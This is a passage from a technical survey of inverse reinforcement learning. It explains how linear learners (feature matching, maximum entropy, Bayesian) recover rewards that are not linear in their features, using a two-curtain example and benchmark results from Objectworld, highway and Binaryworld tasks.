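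### When the events are unknown too

A learner may not be told which places matter. In a warehouse, for example, it might see a robot move from cell to cell without being told which cell is the pickup point. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer the labelling function together with the reward machine. The same inference applies, but the histories are sequences of cells, and the solver has to determine which cells produce the same event.

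One of their tests closely resembles the delivery example. A robot on a grid of 16 cells goes back and forth between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone of four cells. The algorithm recovered the machine from the expert's action probabilities after histories of up to nine cells, and it gave separate labels to the pickup point, the drop-off point and the danger zone. All 12 solutions were the same apart from the names of nodes and events.

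The number of histories makes it hard to examine every pair. In the patrol task, histories of up to nine cells produced about 414 million pairs, which took up almost 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues therefore choose which pairs to examine. They take a sample of the many machines that fit short histories, then look for two longer histories that lead to the same node in about half of the sampled machines and to different nodes in the other half. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, the learner can rule out every machine in which they lead to the same node.

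| Patrol task | All histories | Chosen histories |
|---|---|---|
| Longest history | 9 | 13 |
| Pairs stored | 414 million | 0.29 million |
| Memory for the pairs | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Average running time | 7,186 seconds | 3,545 seconds |

In the warehouse, the method found the right machine in all 15 trials by length 12 when it compared 100 candidate machines at a time. Choosing pairs at random had made almost no progress by length 20.

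These savings depend on asking what the expert would do after any given history. This is easy with a simulated expert, but a person would have to imagine having walked a particular route of a dozen cells and then give a probability for each possible next move. Shehab and colleagues describe the framework as a foundation rather than a complete practical solution, since it assumes a finite set of states and does not yet handle estimation errors from limited data.

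If the person can describe the task, a designer doesn't have to infer the machine from behaviour. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the machine from a description in ordinary language, and a second model that can interpret images to identify the events. Because a single mistaken event could put the machine in the wrong node for the rest of the run, the system keeps a probability for each node instead of choosing one. In tests on a grid, with a robot arm and in a three-dimensional world, it completed tasks more often than methods in which a model derives the reward directly from images.

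### Thirsty mice

Animals cannot describe their tasks, so researchers have to infer their goals from how they move. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency for Characterizing Animal Behaviors*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied mice whose goals change over time. In their model, a mouse is always in one of several hidden modes, such as looking for water or going home. Each mode has its own reward, and the chance of switching to another mode depends on the current mode and the mouse's location.

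A mode is a kind of memory, like the node of a reward machine, but it changes with some probability instead of following a fixed rule. The model can also let the reward depend on the last few locations. This window is simpler to set up than a reward machine, but it drops older events. If a delivery robot picked up a parcel and then waited long enough, the pickup would no longer be in its window.

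Ke and colleagues first tested the model on a simulated grid of 25 cells, where the agent switched between looking for water and going home. The water reward depended on the current and previous cells, because a water port gave water only once per visit. They fitted four versions of the model and an older method that assumes a single reward to 160 runs of 500 steps each. Only the full version, in which switching depended on location and reward depended on the current and previous cells, recovered the rewards accurately.

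The real data came from ten thirsty mice that explored a maze with 127 locations for seven hours in the dark. One location provided water, at most once every 90 seconds. The full model again predicted unseen movements better than the versions without these dependencies, and found three modes: seeking water, going home and exploring. In the exploring mode, on a scale from 0 to 1, it assigned a mouse already at the water port a reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying. It assigned a mouse coming from elsewhere 0.7 for reaching the port. A reward that depended only on the current location would have to be the same for arriving at the port and staying there.

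This result is weaker evidence for long memory than it may seem, because a reward that depends on the previous and current locations is still a Markov reward in the broad sense: it depends only on a state and the next state. Versions with windows of three and four locations predicted the maze data better still, which is stronger evidence. Ke and colleagues suggest that the mice may have relied on a longer history because they did not know the whole maze. If so, the mice may have used memory to find their way, and what they wanted need not have depended on it.

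In a third dataset, adding the previous state to the reward made predictions worse. The data recorded mice wandering around an empty arena as a sequence of short actions, such as grooming and sniffing. Ke and colleagues believe the result came from the way they prepared the data, because they had merged repeated actions and removed rare ones, so the time between two entries varied. They also conclude that this behaviour depends only on the current state. The first explanation weakens this conclusion, because data that have lost their timing cannot show that earlier states had no effect on the mice's behaviour.

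## What weights does each kind of linear learner recover?

A linear learner returns weights even when no weights fit the person's preferences. The weights and the resulting behaviour depend on the method, and comparing several methods on the same problem shows this most clearly.

In the earlier example of the window with two curtains, suppose a robot chooses one of the four arrangements (1,1), (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0) each morning, where the first number is 1 if the left curtain is open and the second is 1 if the right one is. The owner's "both or neither" reward is 1 if the curtains match and 0 if they don't, and no weights on the two features fit it. To show the robot what to do, the owner opens both curtains on half the mornings and closes both on the other half, earning a reward of 1 every time. Each morning is a separate decision, so discounting doesn't apply and the owner's feature expectations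 are the averages, (1/2, 1/2).

### Feature matching

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm builds up a list of policies until some mixture of them has the same feature expectations as the expert:

1. Choose any starting policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, that put the expert's value above that of every listed policy by the largest possible margin.
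3. Stop if the margin is below a small tolerance.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for these weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

The program then finds the mixture of listed policies whose feature expectations are closest to the expert's. To follow it, the robot picks one policy at random at the start of each run, with the mixture's probabilities. The designer can instead inspect the policies and choose one, and with k features needs to look at no more than k + 1 of them.

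*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the weights in step 2 as a classifier that separates the expert from the policies found so far. Step 4 searches for a policy that this classifier would misclassify as the expert.

Suppose the starting policy is always (1,0). The owner's averages minus this policy's are (−0.5, 0.5), so step 2 gives weights of about −0.71 and 0.71. The best arrangement under these weights is (0,1), which the algorithm adds to the list. The owner's averages are now halfway between those of the two policies, so no weights score the owner above both, and the algorithm stops. Its mixture chooses (1,0) half the time and (0,1) half the time. This mixture has the same averages as the owner but earns 0, because the curtains never match. Inspecting the listed policies would not help, since both earn 0.

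If the starting policy is always (1,1), the same steps add (0,0) to the list, and the mixture earns 1. The algorithm allows any starting policy, so the same demonstrations can produce either the best or the worst possible behaviour.

The final weights carry no information about the owner either. In the run that starts from (1,0), any two equal weights, whether positive, negative or zero, give the final margin of zero. In the run that starts from (1,1), any two weights that add up to zero give that margin. A simpler version of the algorithm sets the weights to the gap between the expert's averages and those of the current mixture, and it ends with both weights at zero.

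In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire set up a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the weights that make it look worst relative to the expert. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so the designer has to know beforehand that more of each feature is better. With that knowledge, the learner can outperform a bad expert. In a driving simulator, a demonstrator who tried to hit other cars had 2.23 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced that rate, while Syed and Schapire's method had no collisions.

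In the two-curtain example, the game starts with weights of 1/2 each. The best policy is always (1,1), which exceeds the owner's averages equally on both features, so the weights never change and the robot earns 1. But this result depends on how the designer coded the features. If the second feature is instead 1 when the right curtain is closed, the same algorithm opens the left curtain, closes the right one and earns 0. Syed and Schapire recommend including both a feature and its negative when the designer is unsure of the sign, but the learner then goes back to matching the expert's averages.

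### Maximum entropy

Many mixtures can have the same feature expectations, and Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that feature matching gives no principled way to choose among them. They choose the distribution with the highest entropy, which is the one that spreads probability over paths as evenly as matching allows. A path is a complete sequence of states and actions, and when the environment has no randomness its probability takes the form

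P(path) = e^(w·f) / Z

where f is the path's feature total and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm finds the weights as follows:

1. Start with any weights.
2. Compute the probability of each path, and from these the learner's expected feature totals.
3. Subtract the learner's totals from the expert's.
4. Move each weight a small step in the direction of its difference, and repeat from step 2 until the differences are zero.

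A long task has too many paths to list, so the program works backwards from the end to find the probability of each action, then forwards from the start to find how often the learner visits each state.

In the curtain example, each path is a single arrangement. If the weights start at 1 and 0, the learner opens the left curtain with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. The owner opens it half the time, so the first weight falls. Whatever the starting weights, the process stops only when both are zero. All four arrangements then have probability 1/4, and the robot's average reward is 1/2.

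The demonstrations contain evidence of the owner's preference, but the algorithm discards it when updating the weights. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) splits the update into two steps. The program first compares how often the expert and the learner visit each state, then converts those differences into changes to the reward parameters. When the learner's weights are zero, the owner's frequency is higher than the learner's by 1/4 for each matching arrangement and lower by 1/4 for each mismatched one. To update the left curtain's weight, the program adds the differences for the two arrangements in which that curtain is open, which gives 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. The right curtain's weight gets the same result. If the product of the two features were on the feature list, its weight would rise, because only (1,1) counts towards it and the difference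 there is 1/4. The paper replaces the weighted sum with a neural network, which can use the differences that cancel here.

The same kind of loss can occur in practice. Ziebart and colleagues modelled the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, describing each route by 22 counts: the miles driven on roads of each type, each speed and each number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. A route with a mile of fast single-lane road and a mile of slow multi-lane road has the same speed and lane counts as one with a mile of fast multi-lane road and a mile of slow single-lane road. If the other counts are also equal, the model gives both routes the same probability, even for a driver who avoids only fast single-lane roads. Still, the model's most likely route covered, on average, 79 per cent of the distance that the driver actually took, compared with 72 per cent for the route with the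 shortest expected time.

### Bayesian inference

A Bayesian learner gives each possible reward a probability instead of choosing one. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proceed in these steps:

1. Choose a prior, which gives the probability of each reward before any demonstrations.
2. Assume that in state s the expert takes action a with a probability proportional to e^(αQ*(s,a)). Here Q* is the value of taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards, and α measures how reliably the expert picks good actions. This is a softmax choice model.
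3. Multiply the prior by the probability of the observed choices. After rescaling, the result is the posterior, the probability of each reward given the demonstrations.
4. Draw samples from the posterior by a random walk, which makes small changes to the reward and accepts probable changes more often than improbable ones.
5. Average the sampled rewards and find the best policy for the average.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that the last step gives the policy with the smallest expected loss under the posterior. Their original method learns a separate reward for each state, so it could learn "both or neither" if each arrangement had its own reward. The linear version has a prior over the two weights instead.

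Let α be 1, and suppose the learner sees n mornings, half with both curtains open and half with both closed. Each weight w then contributes the factor

[σ(w) × (1 − σ(w))]^(n/2), where σ(w) = 1/(1 + e^(−w))

to the probability of the choices. This factor is largest at w = 0, and it becomes narrower as n grows. The standard deviation of each weight under the posterior is about 2/√n, which is 0.2 after 100 mornings and 0.02 after 10,000. After 100 mornings, the observed choices are about 160,000 times less probable under weights of 1 and 0 than under zero weights. More data therefore makes the learner more confident that the owner cares about neither curtain.

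If the prior is symmetric around zero, the average reward is zero for every arrangement, so all policies tie. The robot's true reward can then be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how the program breaks ties.

Zero weights explain the owner's behaviour poorly, since they predict mismatched curtains on half the mornings and the owner never mismatches them. But the posterior only compares pairs of weights with one another, and every other pair explains the choices even less well. Letting the learner ask for more demonstrations does not necessarily prevent this error. Arora and Doshi describe an extension in which the learner asks for them in states where it is most uncertain about the expert's action probabilities. Here the learner would be nearly certain that each arrangement has a probability of 1/4, so it would have little reason to ask.

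### When the demonstrations are slightly unbalanced

Real demonstrations would rarely be exactly balanced. Suppose the owner opens both curtains on 51 mornings out of 100 and closes both on 49. The maximum entropy weights are then ln(51/49), or 0.04, on each curtain. The robot's behaviour depends heavily on how it uses what it has learned:

| Method | Behaviour | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
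| Feature matching, starting from (1,0) | (1,0) and (0,1) 49% of the time each, (1,1) 2% | 0.02 |
| Maximum entropy, choosing at random with the learned probabilities | Each arrangement about a quarter of the time | 0.50 |
| Maximum entropy or Bayesian, choosing the best arrangement under the learned reward | Always (1,1) | 1 |

The robot in the last row does what the owner wants, but only because of a tiny difference in the learned reward. If the right curtain is stiff and the designer subtracts 0.05 for the effort of opening it, (1,0) scores 0.04 and (1,1) scores 0.03. The robot then opens only the left curtain, which gives the owner no reward, even though the owner would gladly have accepted 0.05 of effort for a reward of 1.

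### An expert who always opens both curtains

Suppose the owner opens both curtains every morning, although they would be equally happy with both closed. The averages are then (1,1), and only the policy of always choosing (1,1) produces them.

All the methods learn to imitate this owner. Starting from (0,0), feature matching finds weights of about 0.71 on each curtain and then the correct policy. Under maximum entropy the weights keep growing, because the learner's averages approach 1 but never reach it. The robot chooses (1,1) 91 per cent of the time with weights of 3, and 99 per cent with weights of 5. For a Bayesian learner with a normal prior (mean 0, standard deviation 1) on each weight, the most probable weights after 100 mornings are about 3.4 each.

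Then the mechanism breaks, and the robot can open either curtain but not both. The owner now wants both closed but, as with the jammed curtain earlier, positive weights make the robot open one. If the maximum entropy robot samples from its learned probabilities, it closes both curtains 2.4 per cent of the time with weights of 3, and 0.3 per cent of the time with weights of 5. An untrained robot with zero weights would close both a third of the time. Larger weights made the robot imitate the owner more closely before the breakdown, but they make it do worse afterwards.

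The linear reward causes only part of the problem. Someone who wants as many curtains open as possible would also choose (1,1) every morning, so no learner can use these demonstrations to distinguish that person from the owner. Adding the product of the features would not be enough, because the first maximum entropy update from zero raises the weights on both curtains as well as the weight on the product, and the robot would still rank (1,0) above (0,0). The robot also needs demonstrations of what the owner does on mornings when (1,1) is unavailable.

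Those mornings do not solve the problem for a learner with only the two original features. Suppose the left curtain is jammed shut on a share q of the mornings in the data. The owner keeps the right curtain closed on those mornings and opens both on the others. The maximum entropy weight on the right curtain is then ln((1 − q)/q), which is 2.2 if the left curtain jams 10 per cent of the time and −1.4 if it jams 80 per cent of the time. A robot that chooses the best arrangement under the first weight opens the right curtain even when the left one is stuck, while a robot using the second keeps it closed even when the left one works. Like the driver's weight on speed, the learned weight is an average over circumstances, although the owner's preference never changes.

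### Averages without combinations

When each demonstration is a single choice from the same set of options, all these learners use only the average of each feature and, in the Bayesian case, the number of observations. An owner who always wants exactly one curtain open, and alternates between left and right, has the same averages of (1/2, 1/2) as the owner who wants the curtains to match. An indifferent owner who chooses all four arrangements equally often also has these averages. Maximum entropy and Bayesian inference therefore learn zero weights from all three, although the first two owners want opposite things.

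In longer tasks, the maximum entropy learner still relies on the expert's total for each feature, while the Bayesian learner also uses the state in which the expert took each action. The Bayesian learner therefore has more information about the weights, but it still cannot represent the combination because its reward is a weighted sum.

The softmax model can also lead to different weights for the same habits when the layout of junctions changes. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. Their model gives each route a probability of 1/3. A softmax choice at each junction gives the separate route 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each, because those two count as one option at the first junction. If a driver used all three equally often, fitting this softmax with α = 1 would make the driver appear to value the two overlapping routes ln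 2, or about 0.69, more than the separate one.

### How much value the learner can lose

When the true reward is not linear, the possible loss has two parts, one from imperfect matching and one from the residual. Write the true reward as

R(s) = w·φ(s) + c + e(s)

where c is a constant and e(s) is the residual, and let e_max be the largest size of the residual in any state. For an expert's policy π_E and a learner's policy π̂, the difference in value is

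V(π_E) − V(π̂) = w·(μ(π_E) − μ(π̂)) + E_expert[Σ γ^t e(s_t)] − E_learner[Σ γ^t e(s_t)]

The constant cancels as long as both policies run for the same number of steps. As in the matching guarantee, the first term is at most the length of w multiplied by the distance between the two sets of feature expectations. Each of the other two totals has a size of at most e_max(1 + γ + γ² + …) = e_max/(1 − γ). In the worst case, the residuals help the expert and hurt the learner, so

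loss ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π_E) − μ(π̂)‖ + 2e_max/(1 − γ)

Syed and Schapire's guarantee includes the term 2e_max/(1 − γ). They define the representation error as the smallest e_max that any allowed weights can achieve.

A designer can reduce the first part of the bound by collecting more demonstrations and matching them more closely. This matters because *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning* (2010) found that the quality of learned policies is highly sensitive to errors in the estimated feature counts. More data cannot reduce the second part, which depends only on the true reward and the feature list.

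For the curtains there is only one step, so 1/(1 − γ) becomes 1. The best fit has zero weights and a constant of 1/2, which leaves residuals of 1/2 for matching curtains and −1/2 for mismatched ones. No other fit can do better, because the four residuals, with the signs of the interaction test, must add up to 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. The bound is 0 + 2 × 1/2 = 1. The feature-matching robot that started from (1,0) earned 0 while the owner earned 1, so it lost exactly as much as the bound allows.

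Without the constant, every linear reward is 0 at (0,0), where the true reward is 1, so the largest residual would be at least 1 and the bound at least 2. With the constant, the bound is also tight when the task repeats. If the owner and the robot choose every day with γ = 0.99, the owner's value is 100, the robot's is 0, and the bound is 100.

The reward for one morning lies between 0 and 1, so a bound of 1 on the loss tells us nothing new, even though it is tight. The bound is also the same whoever gives the demonstrations. For the owner who always opens both curtains, it allows a loss of 1, although a robot that matches that owner's averages exactly loses nothing.

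The bound is more informative when the combination is a small part of what the person wants. Suppose an open left curtain is worth 0.5, an open right curtain 0.3, and matching curtains an extra 0.04. A linear reward with weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and a constant of 0.02 is always within 0.02 of the true reward. A robot that matches the owner's averages exactly therefore loses at most 0.04 per morning.

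## How badly did linear learners behave in experiments?

Between 2010 and 2015, researchers designed three simulated tasks: a highway, a grid of coloured objects called Objectworld, and a grid of coloured cells called Binaryworld. No weighted sum of the available features can express the rewards in these tasks. Linear learners usually did worse on them than learners that could represent combinations of features, sometimes much worse. However, the tasks also gave the learners many irrelevant features, which explain part of the gap.

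### A car that slows down too much

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) introduced FIRL, which builds its own features from a large collection of simple ones that the designer supplies. It combines the simple features that matter for the demonstrations into logical conjunctions, such as "fast and near a police car". The learned reward applies to any new environment where the simple features are defined.

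The test used a simulated highway on which a car can drive at speeds from 1 to 4. Two experts drive fast, except that the "lawful" expert does not speed in the right lane and the "outlaw" expert does not speed near police cars. Both preferences depend on context, as does the driver's preference about schools.

The two linear learners were Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and maximum margin planning (MMP), which searches for weights that make the expert's policy score higher than every other policy by a margin. In the table, feature distance is the gap between a learner's feature expectations and the expert's.

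| Learner | Lawful: wrong actions | Lawful: feature distance | Lawful: average speed | Outlaw: wrong actions | Outlaw: feature distance | Outlaw: average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| MMPBoost (S) | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| MMPBoost (L) | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 | 25.6% | 0.067 | 1.795 |
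| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |
| MMP (linear) | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng (linear) | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

In the lawful task, FIRL drove almost as fast as the expert, while the two linear learners were barely faster than the random baseline. MMP's car drove a short distance and then slowed to speed 1. At that speed it could not break either rule, but it gave up most of what the expert wanted. The error rates understate this failure, because MMP chose the wrong action only 4.1 percentage points more often than FIRL but drove less than half as fast.

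The results for MMPBoost suggest that a linear reward's inability to represent the exception to driving fast only partly explains the slow driving. MMPBoost starts with a linear reward, trains decision trees to tell the expert's path from the current policy's path, and adds the trees as new features. It can therefore represent combinations, but its car was exactly as slow as MMP's. Levine and colleagues attribute this to the number of irrelevant features, which MMPBoost has no mechanism for ignoring.

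They also tried starting MMPBoost with a single feature. In the version marked (S), that feature indicated speed 1, the speed at which the other algorithms wrongly drove. The lawful car's average speed then equalled the expert's to three decimal places, but the learner still got the combinations wrong, like the robot that served dry tea bags and plain hot water. The lawful car sometimes sped in the right lane, and the outlaw car frequently sped near police.

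Abbeel and Ng's algorithm had a feature distance of 0.202, close to the random baseline's 0.220. The algorithm is designed to match feature expectations, and this does not require the true reward to be linear. Something besides the missing conjunctions therefore probably contributed to its poor result.

### Objectworld and the police task

A year later, in their paper on Gaussian processes, Levine and colleagues introduced a second nonlinear learner, GPIRL. It predicts a state's reward from the rewards of states with similar features, and measures the similarity of two feature vectors x and x′ by

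k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σ λᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

Here β sets the overall scale, and λᵢ measures how relevant feature i is. If one feature has λ = 1 and all the others have λ = 0, two states that differ by 1 in that feature have a similarity of 0.61β, and two that differ by 3 have a similarity of 0.01β. GPIRL learns the λs from the demonstrations, using the maximum entropy model of the expert's choices. It can therefore represent combinations and ignore irrelevant features, so comparing it with a linear learner tests both abilities at once.

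Objectworld is a grid, usually 32 by 32 cells, with objects scattered at random. Each object has an inner and an outer colour. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and each action has a 30 per cent chance of moving it in a different random direction. The true reward is positive in cells that are both within 3 cells of an object with outer colour 1 and within 2 cells of an object with outer colour 2. It is negative in cells that meet only the first condition, and zero everywhere else. Inner colours and all other outer colours don't affect the reward.

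Being near colour 1 is thus good if colour 2 is also near, and bad otherwise. With one indicator for being near each colour, two preferences are enough for a certificate of infeasibility: near both over near colour 2 only, with difference (1,0), and near neither over near colour 1 only, with difference (−1,0). Suppose the positive and negative rewards are 1 and −1 and all four situations are equally common. A least-squares fit gives colour 1 no weight at all:

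| Near colour 1 | Near colour 2 | True reward | Best linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.5 |
| Yes | No | −1 | −0.5 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| No | No | 0 | −0.5 |

An agent with this reward looks for colour 2 and does not care whether colour 1 is nearby.

Levine and colleagues gave the learners between 4 and 128 demonstrations of eight steps each, generated by a noisy expert. They computed the expected value difference in the training world and in four new worlds with the objects placed differently. They repeated each test with eight random worlds. With 16 or more demonstrations, GPIRL's rewards performed as well as the true reward. The linear maximum entropy learner also improved with more demonstrations, but GPIRL consistently outperformed it.

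The second task in the paper was driving on a three-lane highway. The expert drove as fast as possible, up to four times the speed of traffic, but no more than twice the speed of traffic within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. The learners received either continuous features, such as the distance to the nearest police vehicle in each lane, or discrete features, which recorded whether such a distance was below a threshold.

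With discrete features, GPIRL was only modestly better than the other learners on the highway that supplied the demonstrations, but much better on new ones. Levine and colleagues conclude that the other learners had found a reasonable reward but expressed it using the wrong features. This can easily happen when there are many thresholds for each type of vehicle in each lane, because some will coincide with the police vehicles on one stretch of road but not on another. A designer who tested a linear reward only where the learner had observed the expert could therefore miss most of the problem.

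With continuous features, the linear learners had difficulty even on the training highway. One reason is that a linear reward changes by the same amount for every extra car-length of distance, so it cannot represent a zone that ends at two car-lengths.

Levine and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were "intentionally chosen to be challenging for algorithms that construct rewards as linear combinations". They would expect maximum entropy to do about as well as GPIRL if the designer already knew features that make the reward linear. The results therefore show how badly a linear learner can perform when the reward is not linear in its features, but not how often this happens.

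### Conjunctions that a person can read

GPIRL does not give an explicit rule for what it has learned. Choi and Kim's 2013 paper, *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, presented a method that does, called BNP-FIRL. It uses Bayesian inference to learn the features as well as the weights. Its prior favours a short list of conjunctions made from few simple features, any of which may be negated. The random walk that Bayesian learners use to sample weights also samples the conjunctions.

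They tested it on a version of Objectworld with rewards of 1 near both colours, −2 near colour 1 only and 0 elsewhere. BNP-FIRL returned four features:

| Weight | Feature |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | Near colour 1 and near colour 2 |
| −11.53 | Near colour 1 and not near colour 2 |
| −7.29 | Near colour 1, not near colour 2, and colour 3 less than 9 cells away |
| 0.51 | Colour 3 at least 9 cells away |

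The first two are exactly the conjunctions in the true reward. The other two involve a third colour that has no effect on it. Adding up the weights gives the learned reward in each situation:

| Situation | True reward | Learned, colour 3 less than 9 cells away | Learned, colour 3 further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near both colours | 1 | 8.61 | 9.12 |
| Near colour 1 only | −2 | −18.82 | −11.02 |
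| Elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |

The overall scale does not affect the best policy, and the three situations are in the right order in both columns. FIRL needed 21 features for the same task because only one of its conjunctions can apply in each state. BNP-FIRL did about as well as GPIRL when the demonstrations were optimal, and better when the expert sometimes acted at random. It did slightly worse than GPIRL on the highway.

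Choi and Kim also tested the learners on real data from 500 trips by ten taxis in San Francisco. The learners predicted each route from its start and destination, on a map of 20,531 road segments. The simple features were the type of road, its speed limit, its number of lanes, whether it was one-way and the angle of each turn. Unlike the simulations, this task was not designed to make a linear reward fail.

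| Method | Turns predicted correctly | Share of route predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Weights set from feature counts | 83.8% | 43.4% |
| Linear, maximum entropy | 80.3% | 42.8% |
| Linear, Bayesian | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| BNP-FIRL | 86.3% | 48.7% |

Allowing conjunctions improved on the better linear learner by 1.3 percentage points for turns and 1.8 for routes. The two linear learners differed by more than 4 points on both measures, so the choice of learning method mattered more here than the ability to form conjunctions. The gain for routes is uncertain because it is only about 1.5 times its standard error, if the two methods' errors are independent.

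The learned features help explain the small gain, because most of what BNP-FIRL learned about these drivers was already linear in the simple features. Six of the nine learned features involved a single property, such as making a hard left turn, which had the largest penalty. The other three were conjunctions, and the most important of them penalised turning on a highway, except for a soft right turn, which is how a driver takes an exit.

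### Binaryworld

Conjunctions are enough for Objectworld and the highway, where each rule involves only two or three facts. Wulfmeier and colleagues designed Binaryworld in 2015 to be harder. Every cell is randomly blue or red, and nine yes-or-no features record the colours in the three-by-three square around the agent. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise.

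Whether turning a cell blue is an improvement depends on how many other cells are blue. It is an improvement if three others are blue, because the total rises to four, but it makes things worse if four others are blue, because the total rises to five. These two preferences have opposite feature differences, so no weights fit both.

With rewards of 1 and −1 and all patterns equally common, the least-squares weight on each blue cell is about −0.11. The fitted reward is 0.05 for four blue cells and −0.05 for five. It is highest, at 0.49, when all nine cells are red, where the true reward is zero. It explains only about 5 per cent of the variation in the true reward.

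Conjunctions can represent this reward, but it takes many of them, because each one specifies particular cells while the reward depends only on how many are blue. There are 126 ways to choose four cells out of nine and another 126 ways to choose five, so covering every pattern with a nonzero reward takes 252 conjunctions. Wulfmeier and colleagues count all 512 patterns, and give this as the reason for BNP-FIRL's poor performance. The reward would be linear if the features were "exactly four blue" and "exactly five blue".

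GPIRL's errors had a different cause. It assumes that states with similar features have similar rewards, but here changing one cell can turn a positive reward into a negative one, and two patterns that differ in eight cells can have the same reward because both have exactly four blue cells. GPIRL gave correct rewards for some patterns it had seen and inaccurate rewards for patterns it had not seen.

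Deep maximum entropy learning, Wulfmeier and colleagues' neural network method, recovered the reward with high accuracy from 128 demonstrations. On Objectworld, however, it needed more demonstrations than GPIRL to reach the same performance and was slightly more prone to fitting irrelevant colours.

### Later repeats

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* repeated all three tasks with several linear learners, and the nonlinear methods again did better. On the highway task, it also measured the probability of speeding near police, which can't be determined from average speed. The paper's method, which stacks one Gaussian process on another, had the lowest probability. On Binaryworld, this method and GPIRL both did well in the training worlds, but the paper's method did much better in unfamiliar ones.

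Researchers still use Objectworld in 2026, but its reward is no longer always nonlinear. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026), for example, one expert's reward has a positive weight on red being the nearest colour and a negative weight on blue, so a linear learner can represent it exactly.

The original kind of reward appears in an October 2026 repeat by Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They compared linear maximum entropy with the neural network and with two kinds of distance-based reward, using 16 repeats and four new worlds. A distance-based reward has the form

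R(s) = −½d²

where d is the distance between the state's features and a target point that the program learns. In ordinary flat space, d² is a sum of one squared difference per feature, so the features do not interact. In hyperbolic space, which is curved, d² does not split up in this way, and the effect of one feature depends on the others.

The hyperbolic rewards had the lowest expected value difference in both the training worlds and new ones, and this remained true as the number of objects grew. They have one parameter per feature, as the linear reward does, so the linear learner did not do worse for lack of parameters. The test did not include GPIRL. Even with current methods as the comparison, the test gives no reason to revise the older finding that a linear learner does worse on this task.

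### Irrelevant features or missing combinations?

Levine and colleagues attributed the difficulty of Objectworld to its irrelevant features and its nonlinear reward, and *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the same two reasons for a later version. On a 32-by-32 grid, the discrete version has 128 features with two colours, of which the true reward uses only two, and 768 features with 12 colours.

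Several results suggest that irrelevant features account for much of the linear learners' poor performance. In the 2011 tests, linear maximum entropy consistently beat MMPBoost, although of the two only MMPBoost could represent combinations. Adding a prior that pushes most weights towards zero improved maximum entropy further. Levine and colleagues list this version among the three best learners on the police task, alongside GPIRL and FIRL. Maximum entropy probably also benefited from tolerating an imperfect expert, since MMPBoost assumes that the demonstrations are optimal.

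The continuous version of Objectworld is better evidence that nonlinearity also matters. With two colours, it has only four features, two of them irrelevant, yet the linear learner did even worse than with 128 discrete features. But the reward in this version is nonlinear in two ways. It changes abruptly at a certain distance from a single object, and it depends on a combination of objects. The discrete features remove the first nonlinearity but not the second, and there are 124 more of them.

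A cleaner experiment would vary these factors separately. For example, it could include a linear reward with many irrelevant features and a nonlinear reward with none. The loss in the second case would come only from the learner's inability to represent combinations of features.

### Order and real preferences

All three benchmarks have rewards that depend only on the current state, so they cannot show how a learner behaves when someone cares about the order of subtasks.

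These experiments are also limited evidence of what people actually want. In the 2011 police task, people provided some of the demonstrations, and GPIRL learned from these about as well as from simulated ones. But the demonstrators were trying to follow the experimenters' rule, not showing how they like to drive. The San Francisco taxi drivers' true rewards are unknown, so Choi and Kim could measure how well each method predicted a route but not how much a driver would lose by following the prediction.

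Rusu and colleagues looked for interactions between features in the behaviour of people who had been given no instructions. Overhead cameras had recorded visitors in a ceramics gallery with 13 exhibits at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. The features were a visitor's distance from each exhibit and position in the room. The hyperbolic reward predicted the visitors' paths best, and it had 15 parameters while the neural network had 1,601. But there were only 26 paths, and the final test used four of them.

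To measure interaction, they applied the test used for the tea drinker to each pair of exhibits, with distances of 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 1 and 0. This measures how far a fitted reward departs from a sum, however many irrelevant features there are. But a hyperbolic reward almost always contains interactions whatever the visitors did, so a nonzero result is not evidence about them. For example, with two features and a target at (0,0), the test gives 0.12 for features of 0 and 1, compared with zero in flat space.

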